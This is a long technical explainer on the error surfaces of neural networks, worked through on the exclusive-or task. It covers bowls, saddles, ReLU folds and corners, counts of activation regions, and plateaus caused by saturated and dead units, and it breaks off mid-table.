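# The error surface of a neural network: folds, corners and plateaus, how they multiply with the number of weights, and what this means for gradient descent

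## What an error surface is, shown on a network with nine weights

The error surface of a neural network, or loss landscape, is the network's training error as a function of all its weights. A neural network is a formula that turns input numbers into output numbers, and its weights are the adjustable constants in the formula. Each training sample pairs an input with a target, the output the network should give for it. The training error is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. If we treat the error at each setting of the weights as a height, the heights form a surface. With two weights, we could draw this surface as a landscape of hills and valleys. With nine weights, or billions, nobody can draw the whole surface, but slopes, valleys and lowest points mean the same as they do with two.

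Training is a search for a low point on this surface, usually by gradient descent, which starts at a random setting of the weights and repeatedly takes a small step downhill. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current setting, so its success depends on the shape of the surface, and the shape depends on how many weights the network has. The effect of the number of weights is easiest to see on a task small enough to work out by hand.

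### Without hidden units: a bowl in three weights

Exclusive-or is a logical operation on two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its result is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. As a training task, it has four samples: (0, 0) and (1, 1) with target 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) with target 1. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams call it "the classic problem requiring hidden units" in *Learning Internal Representations*, the technical-report version of their 1986 chapter on training networks by gradient descent.

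The plainest model is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds a third weight, the bias, to give the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Take the difference between output and target for each sample, square it, and add up the four squares:

$$E = b^2 + (w_2 + b - 1)^2 + (w_1 + b - 1)^2 + (w_1 + w_2 + b)^2$$

Now write $s = b - 0.5$ and multiply out. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

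$$E = 1 + s^2 + (w_1 + s)^2 + (w_2 + s)^2 + (w_1 + w_2 + s)^2$$

A square is never negative, so the error never drops below 1, and it equals 1 only when $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. Freedman (2019), in a tutorial paper on exclusive-or and error surfaces, gives the same lowest point, (0, 0, 0.5), and the same error. At that point the model outputs 0.5 for every input, so it is wrong by 0.5 on all four samples. The surface is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, which makes it very easy to minimize, but even the best linear model's error is too high.

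Gradient descent reaches that floor without trouble. The gradient, $\nabla E$, is the list of slopes of the error, one for each weight, and every step moves the weights against it:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - h\,\nabla E(w_k)$$

$w$ stands for all the weights and $h$ is the step size, or learning rate. With all three weights at zero, the error is 2 and the slopes are −2, −2 and −4. A step with $h = 0.1$ leads to (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), where the error is 1.12, and the next step leads to (0.12, 0.12, 0.32), where it is 1.04. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, derive the general rule for a smooth surface: one step lowers the error by $h$ times the squared length of the gradient, plus a correction of order $h^2$. For a small enough step, the correction is negligible and the error must fall. For $h = 0.1$ the correction is large, since the leading term alone would give a first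 drop of 2.4 and the actual drop is 0.88.

At the bottom of the bowl all three slopes are zero, so the step has length zero and the descent stops. Any setting of the weights with zero gradient is a critical point. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower error, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere does. A bad local minimum is one whose error is higher than the lowest the network can reach. Gradient descent can't distinguish a bad local minimum from a global one, because the gradient is zero at both.

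A critical point can also be a saddle, from which the error falls in some directions and rises in others. In the smallest example, a model with two weights multiplies the input 1 first by $w$ and then by $v$. The target is 1, so the error is $(vw - 1)^2$. At $v = w = 0$ both slopes are zero and the error is 1. Raising both weights to 0.5 lowers the error to about 0.56, while changing one to 0.5 and the other to −0.5 raises it to about 1.56.

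We can tell these cases apart with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive at a critical point, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, as in the two-weight example, where they are 2 and −2. If none is negative but some are zero, the Hessian alone does not determine which kind of point it is. Flat stretches of this kind are common in neural networks.

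For the exclusive-or bowl, the three curvatures are about 1.3, 2 and 12.7 at every setting of the weights. The largest curvature limits the step size, because above roughly $h = 0.157$ (2 divided by 12.7) each step overshoots the valley by more than the last and the error grows. The smallest determines how quickly the weights settle in the flattest direction. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, about 10 here, is called the condition number, and training is slow when it is high.

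### Two hidden units and nine weights

A hidden unit is a neuron between input and output. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and passes the result through an activation function $f$. The activation function has to bend. If $f$ were a straight line, the whole network would collapse into another linear model with the same floor at error 1. Two choices recur in the work on exclusive-or. One is the hyperbolic tangent,

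$$\tanh(z) = \frac{e^z - e^{-z}}{e^z + e^{-z}}$$

which rises in a smooth S-shape from −1 to 1. The other is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which is zero for negative $z$ and equal to $z$ for positive $z$. A ReLU unit is on for a sample when its $z$ is positive and off otherwise, and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 in between.

The network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, 2-2-1 for short, has the output

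$$y = v_1 f(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + b_1) + v_2 f(w_{21}x_1 + w_{22}x_2 + b_2) + c$$

The formula contains nine adjustable numbers: four weights from the inputs to the hidden units, two hidden biases, two weights from the hidden units to the output, and the output bias $c$. (The word "weight" covers the biases too.) Putting in the four samples gives the error surface in full:

$$\begin{aligned} E ={} & [v_1 f(b_1) + v_2 f(b_2) + c]^2 \\ & + [v_1 f(w_{12} + b_1) + v_2 f(w_{22} + b_2) + c - 1]^2 \\ & + [v_1 f(w_{11} + b_1) + v_2 f(w_{21} + b_2) + c - 1]^2 \\ & + [v_1 f(w_{11} + w_{12} + b_1) + v_2 f(w_{21} + w_{22} + b_2) + c]^2 \end{aligned}$$

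The lowest error on this surface is zero. With ReLU, the network reaches it when the first hidden unit computes $f(x_1 + x_2)$, the second computes $f(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and the output is the first minus twice the second.

| Input | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

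The surface now has a lower minimum, but it is no longer a bowl. If the two hidden units swap places, each keeping its weights, the output stays the same for every input, so the error is again zero at a different point of the nine-dimensional space. Halfway between these two points, both hidden units have incoming weights of 1, a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.5, and the error is 6.75. On a bowl, the point halfway between two lowest points would be just as low. Petersen and Zech note that the same swap is possible in every network with one hidden layer, so a surface with one global minimum generally has several.

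If the second unit's bias changes from −1 to −1.5 and its outgoing weight from −2 to −4, the network still gets all four samples exactly right. Values in between also work if the two weights change together, so the floor of the valley is a continuous curve rather than a set of isolated points. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) studied exclusive-or in the same nine-dimensional space and reports that training converges efficiently toward zero error while the individual weights keep drifting. Something like this curve may explain the drift.

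### Counting weights

Each hidden unit in a single layer adds two input weights, one bias and one output weight, so a 2-n-1 network has $4n + 1$ weights. With two hidden layers of $p$ and $q$ units, every unit in the second layer also connects to every unit in the first, so a 2-p-q-1 network has $pq + 3p + 2q + 1$ weights. Both counts follow from a general rule in Petersen and Zech's book that each layer adds its number of units times one more than the number in the previous layer.

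A 2-9-1 network and a 2-4-4-1 network therefore both have 37 weights. Freedman uses this pair, which keeps the number of weights fixed while changing their arrangement. Their error surfaces have the same number of dimensions, but in the first network each hidden unit acts directly on the output, while in the second, four of the eight hidden units act only through the other four. Adding weights can mean adding units to a layer (width) or adding layers (depth), and the two may affect the surface differently.

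### More folds, yet faster training

Freedman compared error surfaces for tanh and ReLU networks in three-dimensional charts and observed that networks with more weights have surfaces with more folds and corners. A fold is a set of weight settings across which the slope of the surface jumps, like the crease in a sheet of paper. A corner is where two or more folds meet.

Folds come from terms such as $f(b_1)$ in the first line of the error formula. With ReLU, that term is zero while $b_1$ is negative and rises once $b_1$ is positive, so the surface generally has a fold along $b_1 = 0$. Each additional hidden unit adds folds of its own. With tanh, whose slope never jumps, the error surface has no folds in the strict sense, though it can bend sharply enough to look folded on a chart.

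The observation is weak evidence. Freedman describes the approach as pedagogical, and it relies on looking at charts rather than counting folds. A three-dimensional chart can show only two weights and the error, so for a network of 37 weights the other 35 are held at fixed values, and different values could give a different picture. Still, for ReLU networks it is very plausible that the surface becomes more crumpled as weights are added. A more crumpled surface may also have more places where training can get stuck. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) gives some support for this, reporting that the numbers of minima and saddles grow rapidly with the number of units. If these numbers alone determined how hard a network is to train, large networks should be harder to train than small ones.

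Most measurements show the opposite, and one of the earliest used exclusive-or itself. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams report a study by Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, who varied the number of hidden units and counted how many presentations of the samples the network needed to reach an error of 0.01 per pattern. The average fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. Up to about 40 hidden units, the results fit the formula $P = 280 - 33\log_2 H$, where $P$ is the number of presentations and $H$ the number of hidden units, so each doubling of the layer reduced the number of presentations by about 33.

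There are three reasons to discount that result somewhat. A 2-32-1 network has 129 weights against nine, so each presentation takes roughly fourteen times as much arithmetic, and the wide network is quicker only when measured in steps. Chauvin also used the same learning rate, 0.25, for all the widths. With more units contributing to the output, the same rate tends to move the output further at each step, so part of the saving may come from that rather than from a surface that is easier to descend. The group also mostly used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve like tanh that runs from 0 to 1. Networks of such units have no folds, so we can learn little from their speed-up about whether folds do harm.

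*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) trains student networks, some with ReLU and some with sigmoid (logistic) units, to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. As the students get wider, the number of steps to convergence, the largest curvature and the condition number all fall steadily. The drop in curvature is more informative than the drop in steps because it reflects a change in the surface itself, not just in the step size. Petersen and Zech's theoretical work is compatible with these results. They conclude that overparameterisation, which means having more hidden units or weights than the task needs for zero training error, makes it easier to reach a region where every minimum is global.

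The advantage is clearer for width than for depth. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) describes the speed-up from overparameterisation as "well known", and adds a case in which width determined whether training succeeded at all. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, had to find one hidden direction in the data. A narrow autoencoder stayed stuck at the useless all-zero solution, while a wide one with ReLU units found the direction. Networks with squared ReLU units stopped finding it as layers were added, probably because repeated squaring made the numbers inside them explode, but deeper tanh and sigmoid networks still found it.

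Yang and colleagues contrast most sharply with Freedman because they study the same task, exclusive-or, and report that its error surface becomes simpler as hidden units are added. They mean that larger networks have fewer of what they call entropic barriers, not that they have fewer folds. Their measure is entropy in the sense of statistical physics, which reflects how much of the weight space lies at each level of error. An entropic barrier can be a narrow passage rather than a hill, so small compared with the space around it that a search seldom finds it. A surface can gain folds while losing these barriers, because a step across a fold in a hillside may still lead downhill. The two findings conflict only if folds hinder gradient descent.

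## Folds and corners: where the slope jumps, and how fast they multiply

Freedman writes that corners and folds "present problems for gradient search methods" because the slope is not continuous there. How serious the problem is depends on where the folds lie, how much the slope jumps, how many folds there are, and what a training program does when it lands on one. We can work out most of this by hand for a small ReLU network.

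### One fold for every unit and every sample

A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer is on when $z = w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + b_1$ is positive. For the four exclusive-or samples, $z$ equals $b_1$, $w_{12} + b_1$, $w_{11} + b_1$ and $w_{11} + w_{12} + b_1$. Each of these is zero on a plane in the three-dimensional space of the unit's incoming weights. Small changes to these weights affect the sample's error on the side of the plane where the unit is on, but not on the side where it is off. The slope therefore jumps at the plane, and the surface has a fold there.

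Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 1*, writes out the gradient on both sides of such a fold. For the summed squared error, crossing from the off side to the on side adds

$$2\,e\,v\,(x_1, x_2, 1)$$

to the gradient with respect to the unit's two input weights and bias. Here $e$ is the network's output minus the target for that sample, and $v$ is the unit's outgoing weight. If either is zero, the slope doesn't jump, and that part of the plane is not a fold at all. The sign of $ev$ also matters. When it is positive, the surface turns upward at the fold, like the crease at the bottom of a valley. When it is negative, the surface turns downward, like the brow of a hill.

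A tanh unit has no such switch. Its slope, $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, rises smoothly from nearly 0 to 1 and falls back to nearly 0, mostly between $z = -2$ and $z = 2$, so the bend looks like a crease only on a chart that covers a much wider range of $z$. Reed and Marks (1999), in *The Error Surface*, describe the same rounding for classifiers. With units that output only 0 or 1, the error stays constant until the decision boundary crosses a training sample, and then it jumps. S-shaped units turn these jumps into slopes, which are gentler when the weights are smaller. More samples add more jumps, but the jumps are closer together, so the surface looks smoother from a distance. Something similar should hold for ReLU folds if we average the error over the samples, because each sample then contributes a smaller share of the total slope.

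These folds are different from the "fold catastrophe" of catastrophe theory, in which a minimum and a saddle merge and disappear as some outside quantity changes. Take the smooth surface $E = w^3 - 3cw + u^2$, where $w$ and $u$ are weights and $c$ is a constant that depends on the data. For positive $c$ it has a minimum at $w = \sqrt{c}$, $u = 0$ and a saddle at $w = -\sqrt{c}$, $u = 0$. As $c$ shrinks to zero the two points meet, and for negative $c$ neither exists. The slope never jumps, so a tanh network can undergo a fold catastrophe although its error surface has no folds.

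### A slice worked by hand

Freedman charts the 2-2-1 network by varying two weights and fixing the other seven. In one of these slices, the free weights are the first hidden unit's input weights, $a$ and $b$, and that unit's bias is 0.2. The second hidden unit has input weights −0.2 and 0.3 and bias 0.1. The output unit has weights −0.4 and −0.2 and bias 0.3. It is also a ReLU in this version, so it too can switch off.

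For the sample (0, 1), the second hidden unit outputs 0.4 and contributes −0.08 to the output. The network's output is therefore $f(0.22 - 0.4f(b + 0.2))$, where $f$ is ReLU. While $b$ is below −0.2, the first hidden unit is off, the output stays at 0.22, and the squared error is $0.78^2 = 0.6084$. Once $b$ passes −0.2, the output falls, and it reaches zero at $b = 0.35$. From there on the output unit is off and the error stays at 1. Treating the other samples in the same way gives

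$$\begin{aligned} E(a,b) ={} & 0.04 + [1 - f(0.22 - 0.4f(b+0.2))]^2 \\ & + [1 - f(0.3 - 0.4f(a+0.2))]^2 + [f(0.26 - 0.4f(a+b+0.2))]^2 \end{aligned}$$

The constant 0.04 comes from the sample (0, 0), which neither $a$ nor $b$ affects. (This follows from Freedman's general formula. The expanded version that Freedman prints for a network without ReLU contains a stray term. Without that term, it describes a smooth bowl.)

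| Sample | Hidden unit turns on at | Output unit turns off at | Squared error before the first switch | Squared error after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | $b = -0.2$ | $b = 0.35$ | 0.6084 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | $a = -0.2$ | $a = 0.55$ | 0.49 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | $a + b = -0.2$ | $a + b = 0.45$ | 0.0676 | 0 |

Five of these six lines are folds. At $b = -0.2$, for example, the sample's contribution to the slope along $b$ jumps from 0 to 0.624, as the formula above gives for $e = -0.78$ and $v = -0.4$. At $b = 0.35$ it drops from 0.8 to 0. The exception is $a + b = 0.45$, where the output for (1, 1) reaches its target, zero. The slope shrinks to zero as it approaches this line and stays at zero afterwards, so only the curvature jumps. This line would be hard to tell from a fold on a chart.

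The lines $a = -0.2$ and $b = -0.2$ are valley creases, while $a = 0.55$, $b = 0.35$ and $a + b = -0.2$ are brows. The five folds meet at eight corners. Together with the sixth line, the folds divide the slice into 19 pieces, and on each piece the error is a quadratic function or a constant.

The error is constant on six of these patches. Where $a$ and $b$ are both below −0.2, the first hidden unit is off for all three samples in the table and the error is 1.206, the lowest value on the slice. Where $a$ is above 0.55 and $b$ above 0.35, the output unit is off for all three and the error is 2.04. The other four patches lie where one of the two weights is high and the other low, with errors of about 1.53, 1.60, 1.65 and 1.72. All six are flat only in $a$ and $b$, and the surface can still slope along the other seven weights.

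### Fourteen regions for one unit, billions for nine

The 19 pieces are cross-sections of activation regions. An activation region is a part of weight space in which each ReLU unit is on for a fixed set of training samples. The term is also used for parts of input space. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) explains that fixing the weights divides input space into regions where the output is a linear function of the input, while fixing the data divides weight space. Only the division of weight space concerns the error surface.

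We can count the regions for one hidden unit by adding its four planes one at a time. All four pass through the origin, because $z$ is zero for every sample when the unit's three incoming weights are zero. One plane cuts the space into two regions, two planes into four, and three into eight. The fourth plane meets the other three along three lines through the origin, which divide it into six sectors. Each sector cuts one of the eight existing regions in two, so the total is 14.

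We can also get this number from the inputs. The four samples are the corners of a square, and for fixed weights the equation $w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + b_1 = 0$ describes a line. The unit is on for the samples on one side of it. A line can leave all four corners on the same side (one way), separate one corner from the other three (four ways), or separate two neighbouring corners from the other two (two ways). The unit can be on for either side of each of these seven splits, which gives 14 on-off patterns. No line can produce the other two of the 16 possible patterns, exclusive-or and its reverse, because they pair opposite corners.

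Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, give the general formula. For a layer of $k$ ReLU units and $n$ samples, the number of activation regions is

$$\left(2\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{j}\right)^{k}$$

where $d$ is the number of incoming weights per unit. The samples must be in general position, meaning that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent. A bias counts as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so exclusive-or has $d = 3$ and $n = 4$. No three corners of a square lie on a line, so the condition holds, and the bracket is $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$. The exponent is there because each unit has its own weights. Any of the 14 regions for one unit can occur together with any of the 14 for another.

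The number of folds grows much more slowly. Each hidden unit adds four flat folds, one per sample, so a layer of $k$ units has $4k$ folds. Every pair of folds meets in a corner, which gives $4k(4k-1)/2$ corners.

| Hidden units | Flat folds | Pairs of folds that meet | Activation regions | Regions not counting swaps of hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 196 | 105 |
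| 4 | 16 | 120 | 38,416 | 2,380 |
| 9 | 36 | 630 | about 20.7 billion | 497,420 |

Regions that differ only by a swap of hidden units contain copies of the same piece of surface, so the last column counts them once. For nine hidden units, this reduces 20.7 billion regions to fewer than half a million. Freedman was right that a larger ReLU network has more folds and corners, but most of the growth in the number of regions comes from these copies.

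More data has a similar effect. With two inputs and a bias, the bracket in the formula equals $n^2 - n + 2$, so 100 samples in general position give each unit 100 folds and 9,902 regions. Nine such units have 900 folds and roughly $10^{36}$ regions. If there are no more than $d$ samples, as can happen with large images and little data, every unit can produce all $2^n$ on-off patterns.

These counts measure how finely the folds divide the space, not how much of that division matters to a trained network. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study a network with one very wide hidden layer, trained with a little random noise and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They prove that, in the limit of infinite width and vanishing noise, the incoming weights of all the hidden units line up along a limited number of directions, at most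 one less than twice the number of ways to split the samples. For the four exclusive-or inputs that is 13, however many hidden units the network has. The proof relies on idealised limits and some convergence assumptions, so it doesn't guarantee this for any particular finite network, but it suggests that most of the regions may not matter to a trained network.

### A second layer bends the folds

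The formula covers a single layer of ReLU units. It works because the data alone determine where a first-layer unit's folds lie. A second-layer unit receives the first layer's outputs, which change with the first-layer weights. Its folds therefore depend on products of weights from both layers and are curved.

We can see this in the worked slice, where the output is a ReLU unit on top of other ReLU units. The fold at $b = 0.35$ is straight only because the outgoing weight of the first hidden unit is fixed at −0.4. If we call that weight $v$ and let it vary too, the output for (0, 1) reaches zero where $v(b + 0.2) = -0.22$, which is a hyperbola in $v$ and $b$. At $v = -0.8$, the fold lies at $b = 0.075$. A second-layer fold also changes direction where it crosses a first-layer fold, because a first-layer unit switches on or off there and its term enters or leaves the fold's equation.

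Karhadkar and colleagues define activation regions for deep networks in the same way, by listing which units are on for which samples. They don't give an exact count of the patterns that can occur, but we can calculate an upper limit for the two 37-weight networks that Freedman compares, assuming an output without ReLU. In the 2-4-4-1 network, the first layer has at most $14^4$ patterns. Each second-layer unit has at most the full 16, so the second layer has at most $16^4$ for each first-layer pattern. The product is about 2.5 billion, roughly an eighth of the 20.7 billion for the 2-9-1 network. By this measure, arranging the same number of weights in two layers doesn't make the surface more fragmented. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because with curved folds a single pattern may occupy several separate pieces of weight space.

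### What the gradient means on a fold

Exactly on a fold, the surface has one slope on each side and no single gradient. At the point $a = 0.3$, $b = -0.2$ in the worked slice, the first hidden unit is about to switch on for the sample (0, 1). The slope along $a$ is 0.608 on both sides of this fold, but the slope along $b$ jumps from −0.112 just below it to 0.512 just above. The error therefore rises in both directions along $b$, so the fold is a valley crease, and its floor slopes down towards lower $a$.

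A subgradient replaces the gradient where the gradient doesn't exist. At $z = 0$, the slope of ReLU can reasonably be any number $s$ from 0 to 1, the slopes on its two sides. At the point above, the slopes are then 0.608 and $-0.112 + 0.624s$. Setting $s = 0$ gives the gradient from below the fold, and $s = 1$ gives the gradient from above. With $s$ at about 0.18, the second slope is zero, so the step runs straight along the valley floor.

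In theory the choice should almost never come up. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, show for deep ReLU networks that the boundaries between regions have zero volume in weight space, as a line has zero area. The surface is therefore differentiable almost everywhere, and a random starting point has probability zero of lying on a fold. Training steps will often cross folds, but the choice matters only if a step lands exactly on one. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, state the stronger result that if we draw both the starting point and the step size at random, with probability one the value of $s$ makes no difference at any training step.

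That result assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on images of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same order of samples, but with $s = 0$ in one and $s = 1$ in the other. The weights were identical until step 65, when the input to one of the ReLU units came out as exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic and the weights began to differ. The difference disappeared with 64-bit numbers.

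Rounding in effect gives each fold a thickness. To measure the effect, the group drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and checked whether the choice of $s$ changed the gradient anywhere in the data. It did for all of the settings with 16-bit numbers, 40% with 32-bit numbers and none with 64-bit numbers. The share grew with the width and depth of the network and with the number of samples, as we would expect if more units and samples mean more folds. One affected batch of samples was enough to count a setting, and only 0.05% of the batches were affected at 16 bits and 0.0002% at 32 bits. In those batches, however, the effect was large. At 32 bits, the difference between the two gradients was typically about 25 times as long as the gradient for $s = 0$.

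The main software libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, set $s = 0$, which treats a unit at exactly zero as off. This seems to be a good choice. When Bertoin and colleagues trained the image-recognition network VGG11 with other values, accuracy on new images fell once $s$ was more than about 0.1 away from zero. ResNet18, another image-recognition network, was more sensitive, and training it became almost impossible with $s$ above 0.2. Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer during training, removed the effect for VGG11, and the training method Adam reduced it. The missing gradient on a fold is therefore a real numerical issue, but it is minor with the default setting and gives little support to Freedman's worry.

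### Minima that lie on a fold

A more serious possibility is that the lowest point in some neighbourhood lies on a fold. The gradient then never shrinks to zero as training approaches the minimum. For example, a model with one adjustable number, $t$, and output $f(x + t)$ might be trained on two samples, $x = 0$ with target −1 and $x = 1$ with target 1.5. Raising $t$ towards zero reduces the error on the second sample. Above zero, the unit also turns on for the first sample and pushes its output further from −1. The error's slope is −1 just below $t = 0$ and +1 just above, so the surface has a V-shaped minimum at $t = 0$, where the error is 1.25.

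Liu shows that in networks with one hidden layer, a minimum can lie on a fold only if the gradients on both sides are perpendicular to the fold and point away from it, so that the error rises on either side. Only a valley crease can satisfy this, which rules out many folds. For a network consisting of a single ReLU unit, *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that no local minimum lies on the fold of a sample with a positive target. On such a fold the unit's output is zero, which is too low. Turning the unit on reduces that sample's error, so the surface bends downward.

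How common these minima are depends on the error measure. Laurent and von Brecht study the hinge loss, which is zero once a sample is on the correct side by a sufficient margin and grows linearly otherwise. Within each region, this loss is linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers stay fixed. Such a function, for example $vw$, curves downward in some direction wherever it curves upward in another, so it has no minimum inside a region unless it is constant there. All other minima lie on folds. The squared error curves upward, so its minima can also lie inside a region.

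Laurent and von Brecht prove that any minimum on a fold has an error above zero, unless it borders a flat region. For squared error, the jump formula explains why. A V-shaped minimum needs a jump in slope, which requires a sample with a non-zero error, so the total error can't be zero. If the network can fit all the samples exactly, every V-shaped minimum is therefore a local minimum but not a global one.

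The folds disappear where the fit is exact. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer that learn a straight-line function. The error is differentiable wherever the network reproduces the function exactly, even though ReLU has a kink. In the exclusive-or solution with hidden units $f(x_1 + x_2)$ and $f(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the first unit is exactly at its switching point for (0, 0), and the second is at its switching point for both (0, 1) and (1, 0). The solution therefore lies where three switching planes meet, yet the error's slope there is zero in every direction. Training can reach such points. In one of Freedman's runs, the first hidden unit ended with a bias of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, and the second with input weights of 1.1426 and a bias of −1.1426, which puts the network on the same three planes to within rounding.

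Weight decay can also leave trained units on a fold. Liang and colleagues work out the case of two samples with opposite inputs and opposite targets. If the inputs have length 1 or less, any bend in the learned function passes through a training sample, so the unit that creates the bend sits on that sample's fold. If the inputs are longer, the bends don't pass through the samples.

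## Plateaus: flat regions made by saturated, dead and duplicated units

On a plateau, the error is constant or nearly constant in every direction, and the gradient is zero or tiny. The six constant patches of the exclusive-or slice are flat only in the two free weights, so training can continue there by changing the other seven.

Plateaus have at least three causes. An S-shaped unit can saturate, which happens when its input is so far from zero that its slope almost vanishes. A ReLU unit can be off for every training sample, so no gradient passes through it. Two hidden units can have identical incoming weights, so that raising one's outgoing weight and lowering the other's by the same amount doesn't change the output.

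### Saturated units

The gradient for a tanh unit's incoming weights contains the factor $1 - \tanh^2(z)$ for each sample. This factor is 1 at $z = 0$, about 0.07 at $z = 2$ and about 0.00018 at $z = 5$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\tanh(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ is above about 9, so the computed slope is exactly zero.

Large weights are the usual cause of saturation. Suppose a hidden unit in the exclusive-or network has two input weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5. Its $z$ is −0.5 for (0, 0), 0.5 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1.5 for (1, 1). If we multiply both weights and the bias by ten, the unit still separates (0, 0) from the other samples along the same line, but $z$ is now −5, 5, 5 and 15. For the three samples nearest the line, the slope falls from 0.79 to 0.00018, more than 4,000 times smaller. Reed and Marks note that as all the weights of a classifier grow in proportion, its classifications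 eventually stop changing, and after that the error hardly changes however much larger the weights become. This is a reason to start training with small weights.

A saturated hidden unit can still be useful. The unit above makes a sharp, useful binary distinction, and gradient descent can still adjust its outgoing weight, because that weight's gradient depends on the unit's output, which is close to 1 or −1, and not on its slope. But if the unit outputs 1 for every sample, it is no more useful than a second output bias.

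Saturation does more harm in the output unit, because every path from a weight to the error runs through it. Take a logistic output unit with $z = -10$ for a sample whose target is 1. The squared error is almost 1, close to its maximum, but its slope with respect to $z$ is only about −0.00009, so the network learns almost nothing from the sample. Cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, avoids this because its slope with respect to $z$ is the output minus the target, here about −1, but it doesn't help with saturated hidden units.

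Some nearly flat regions have low error, and training should end there. With targets of 0 and 1, an S-shaped output unit can match its targets only if its weights become infinite. Reed and Marks explain that the lowest error therefore often lies at the far end of a trough that runs outward from the origin and has a nearly flat floor. Targets of 0.1 and 0.9 may move the minimum to finite weights, but they may also add a shallow dip at the foot of each cliff, since an output above 0.9 now counts as an error. Cliffs also make plateaus harder to cross. Reed and Marks point out that the flat parts need a large learning rate and the cliffs a small one, so any fixed rate is a compromise.

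### Dead ReLU units

A ReLU unit is dead when it is off for every training sample. Its slope is zero, so its incoming weights get no gradient. Its output is also zero, so its outgoing weight gets none either. A dead ReLU unit therefore doesn't learn at all, while a saturated tanh unit still learns very slowly. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a layer dead if all its units are dead. No gradient reaches the layers before a dead layer unless some connection bypasses it.

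A dead unit in the first hidden layer stays dead under plain gradient descent on a fixed training set. Its inputs are the data, so only a change in its own weights could turn it on, and those weights no longer move. A dead unit in a deeper layer can recover, because its inputs change as the earlier layers train.

Units can be dead from the start. For exclusive-or, a hidden unit has 14 activation regions, and the one where it is off for all four samples is much larger than most of the others. If we draw the two input weights and the bias independently from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, the unit is dead with a probability of about 28%. Both hidden units of a 2-2-1 network are then dead in about 8% of starts. When both are dead and the output has no ReLU, training can only change the output bias. It moves the bias to 0.5 and stops at error 1, which is also the lowest error the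 linear model can reach. With nine hidden units, the chance that all are dead is about one in 100,000.

*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) proves that if the starting weights and biases come from symmetric distributions, a last hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units is entirely off for any given non-zero input with probability $(1/2)^n$. That is 1 in 4 for two units and 1 in 512 for nine. A layer is dead only if it is off for every input, so the risk of death is lower than this. Adding units to a layer lowers the risk, but adding layers raises it, because a single dead layer is enough to block the gradient. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) notes that death becomes increasingly likely as the number of layers goes to infinity. In that paper's experiments, a distribution of starting weights designed to prevent the problem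 greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Units can also die, or nearly die, during training. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) trained variants of two image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. By the end of training, units in layers without skip connections (links that bypass a layer) were generally on less than half the time, and this fraction tended to fall from the input towards the output. Their analysis of a single simplified unit suggests that dying units may converge more slowly, and that this can happen however we choose the starting weights. These results are better evidence of slow learning than of true plateaus, because most of the units weren't strictly dead and ReLU units are normally off for many samples.

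Dead units matter more when the task keeps changing, because a unit that was useless for the old task might have been needed for the new one. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) tested activation functions with different slopes for negative inputs on sequences of tasks. Networks with fewer than about 8% dead units consistently reached final average accuracies of 27–33%, while those with more than 25% fell to 20% or lower. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 with the share of dead units but only −0.11 with the size of the gradient, so a small gradient alone is weak evidence that a network can no longer learn. The share of dead units still leaves much of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the paper attributes some of the failures to high curvature.

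### A dead end on the exclusive-or surface

Freedman's network also has a ReLU at the output, which can create a worse trap. The highest flat patch in the worked slice has an error of 2.04 and includes the point $a = b = 1$. At that point, both input weights of the first hidden unit are 1, its bias is 0.2, and the other weights are as before.

| Sample | Weighted sum at the output unit | Output | Target | Squared error |
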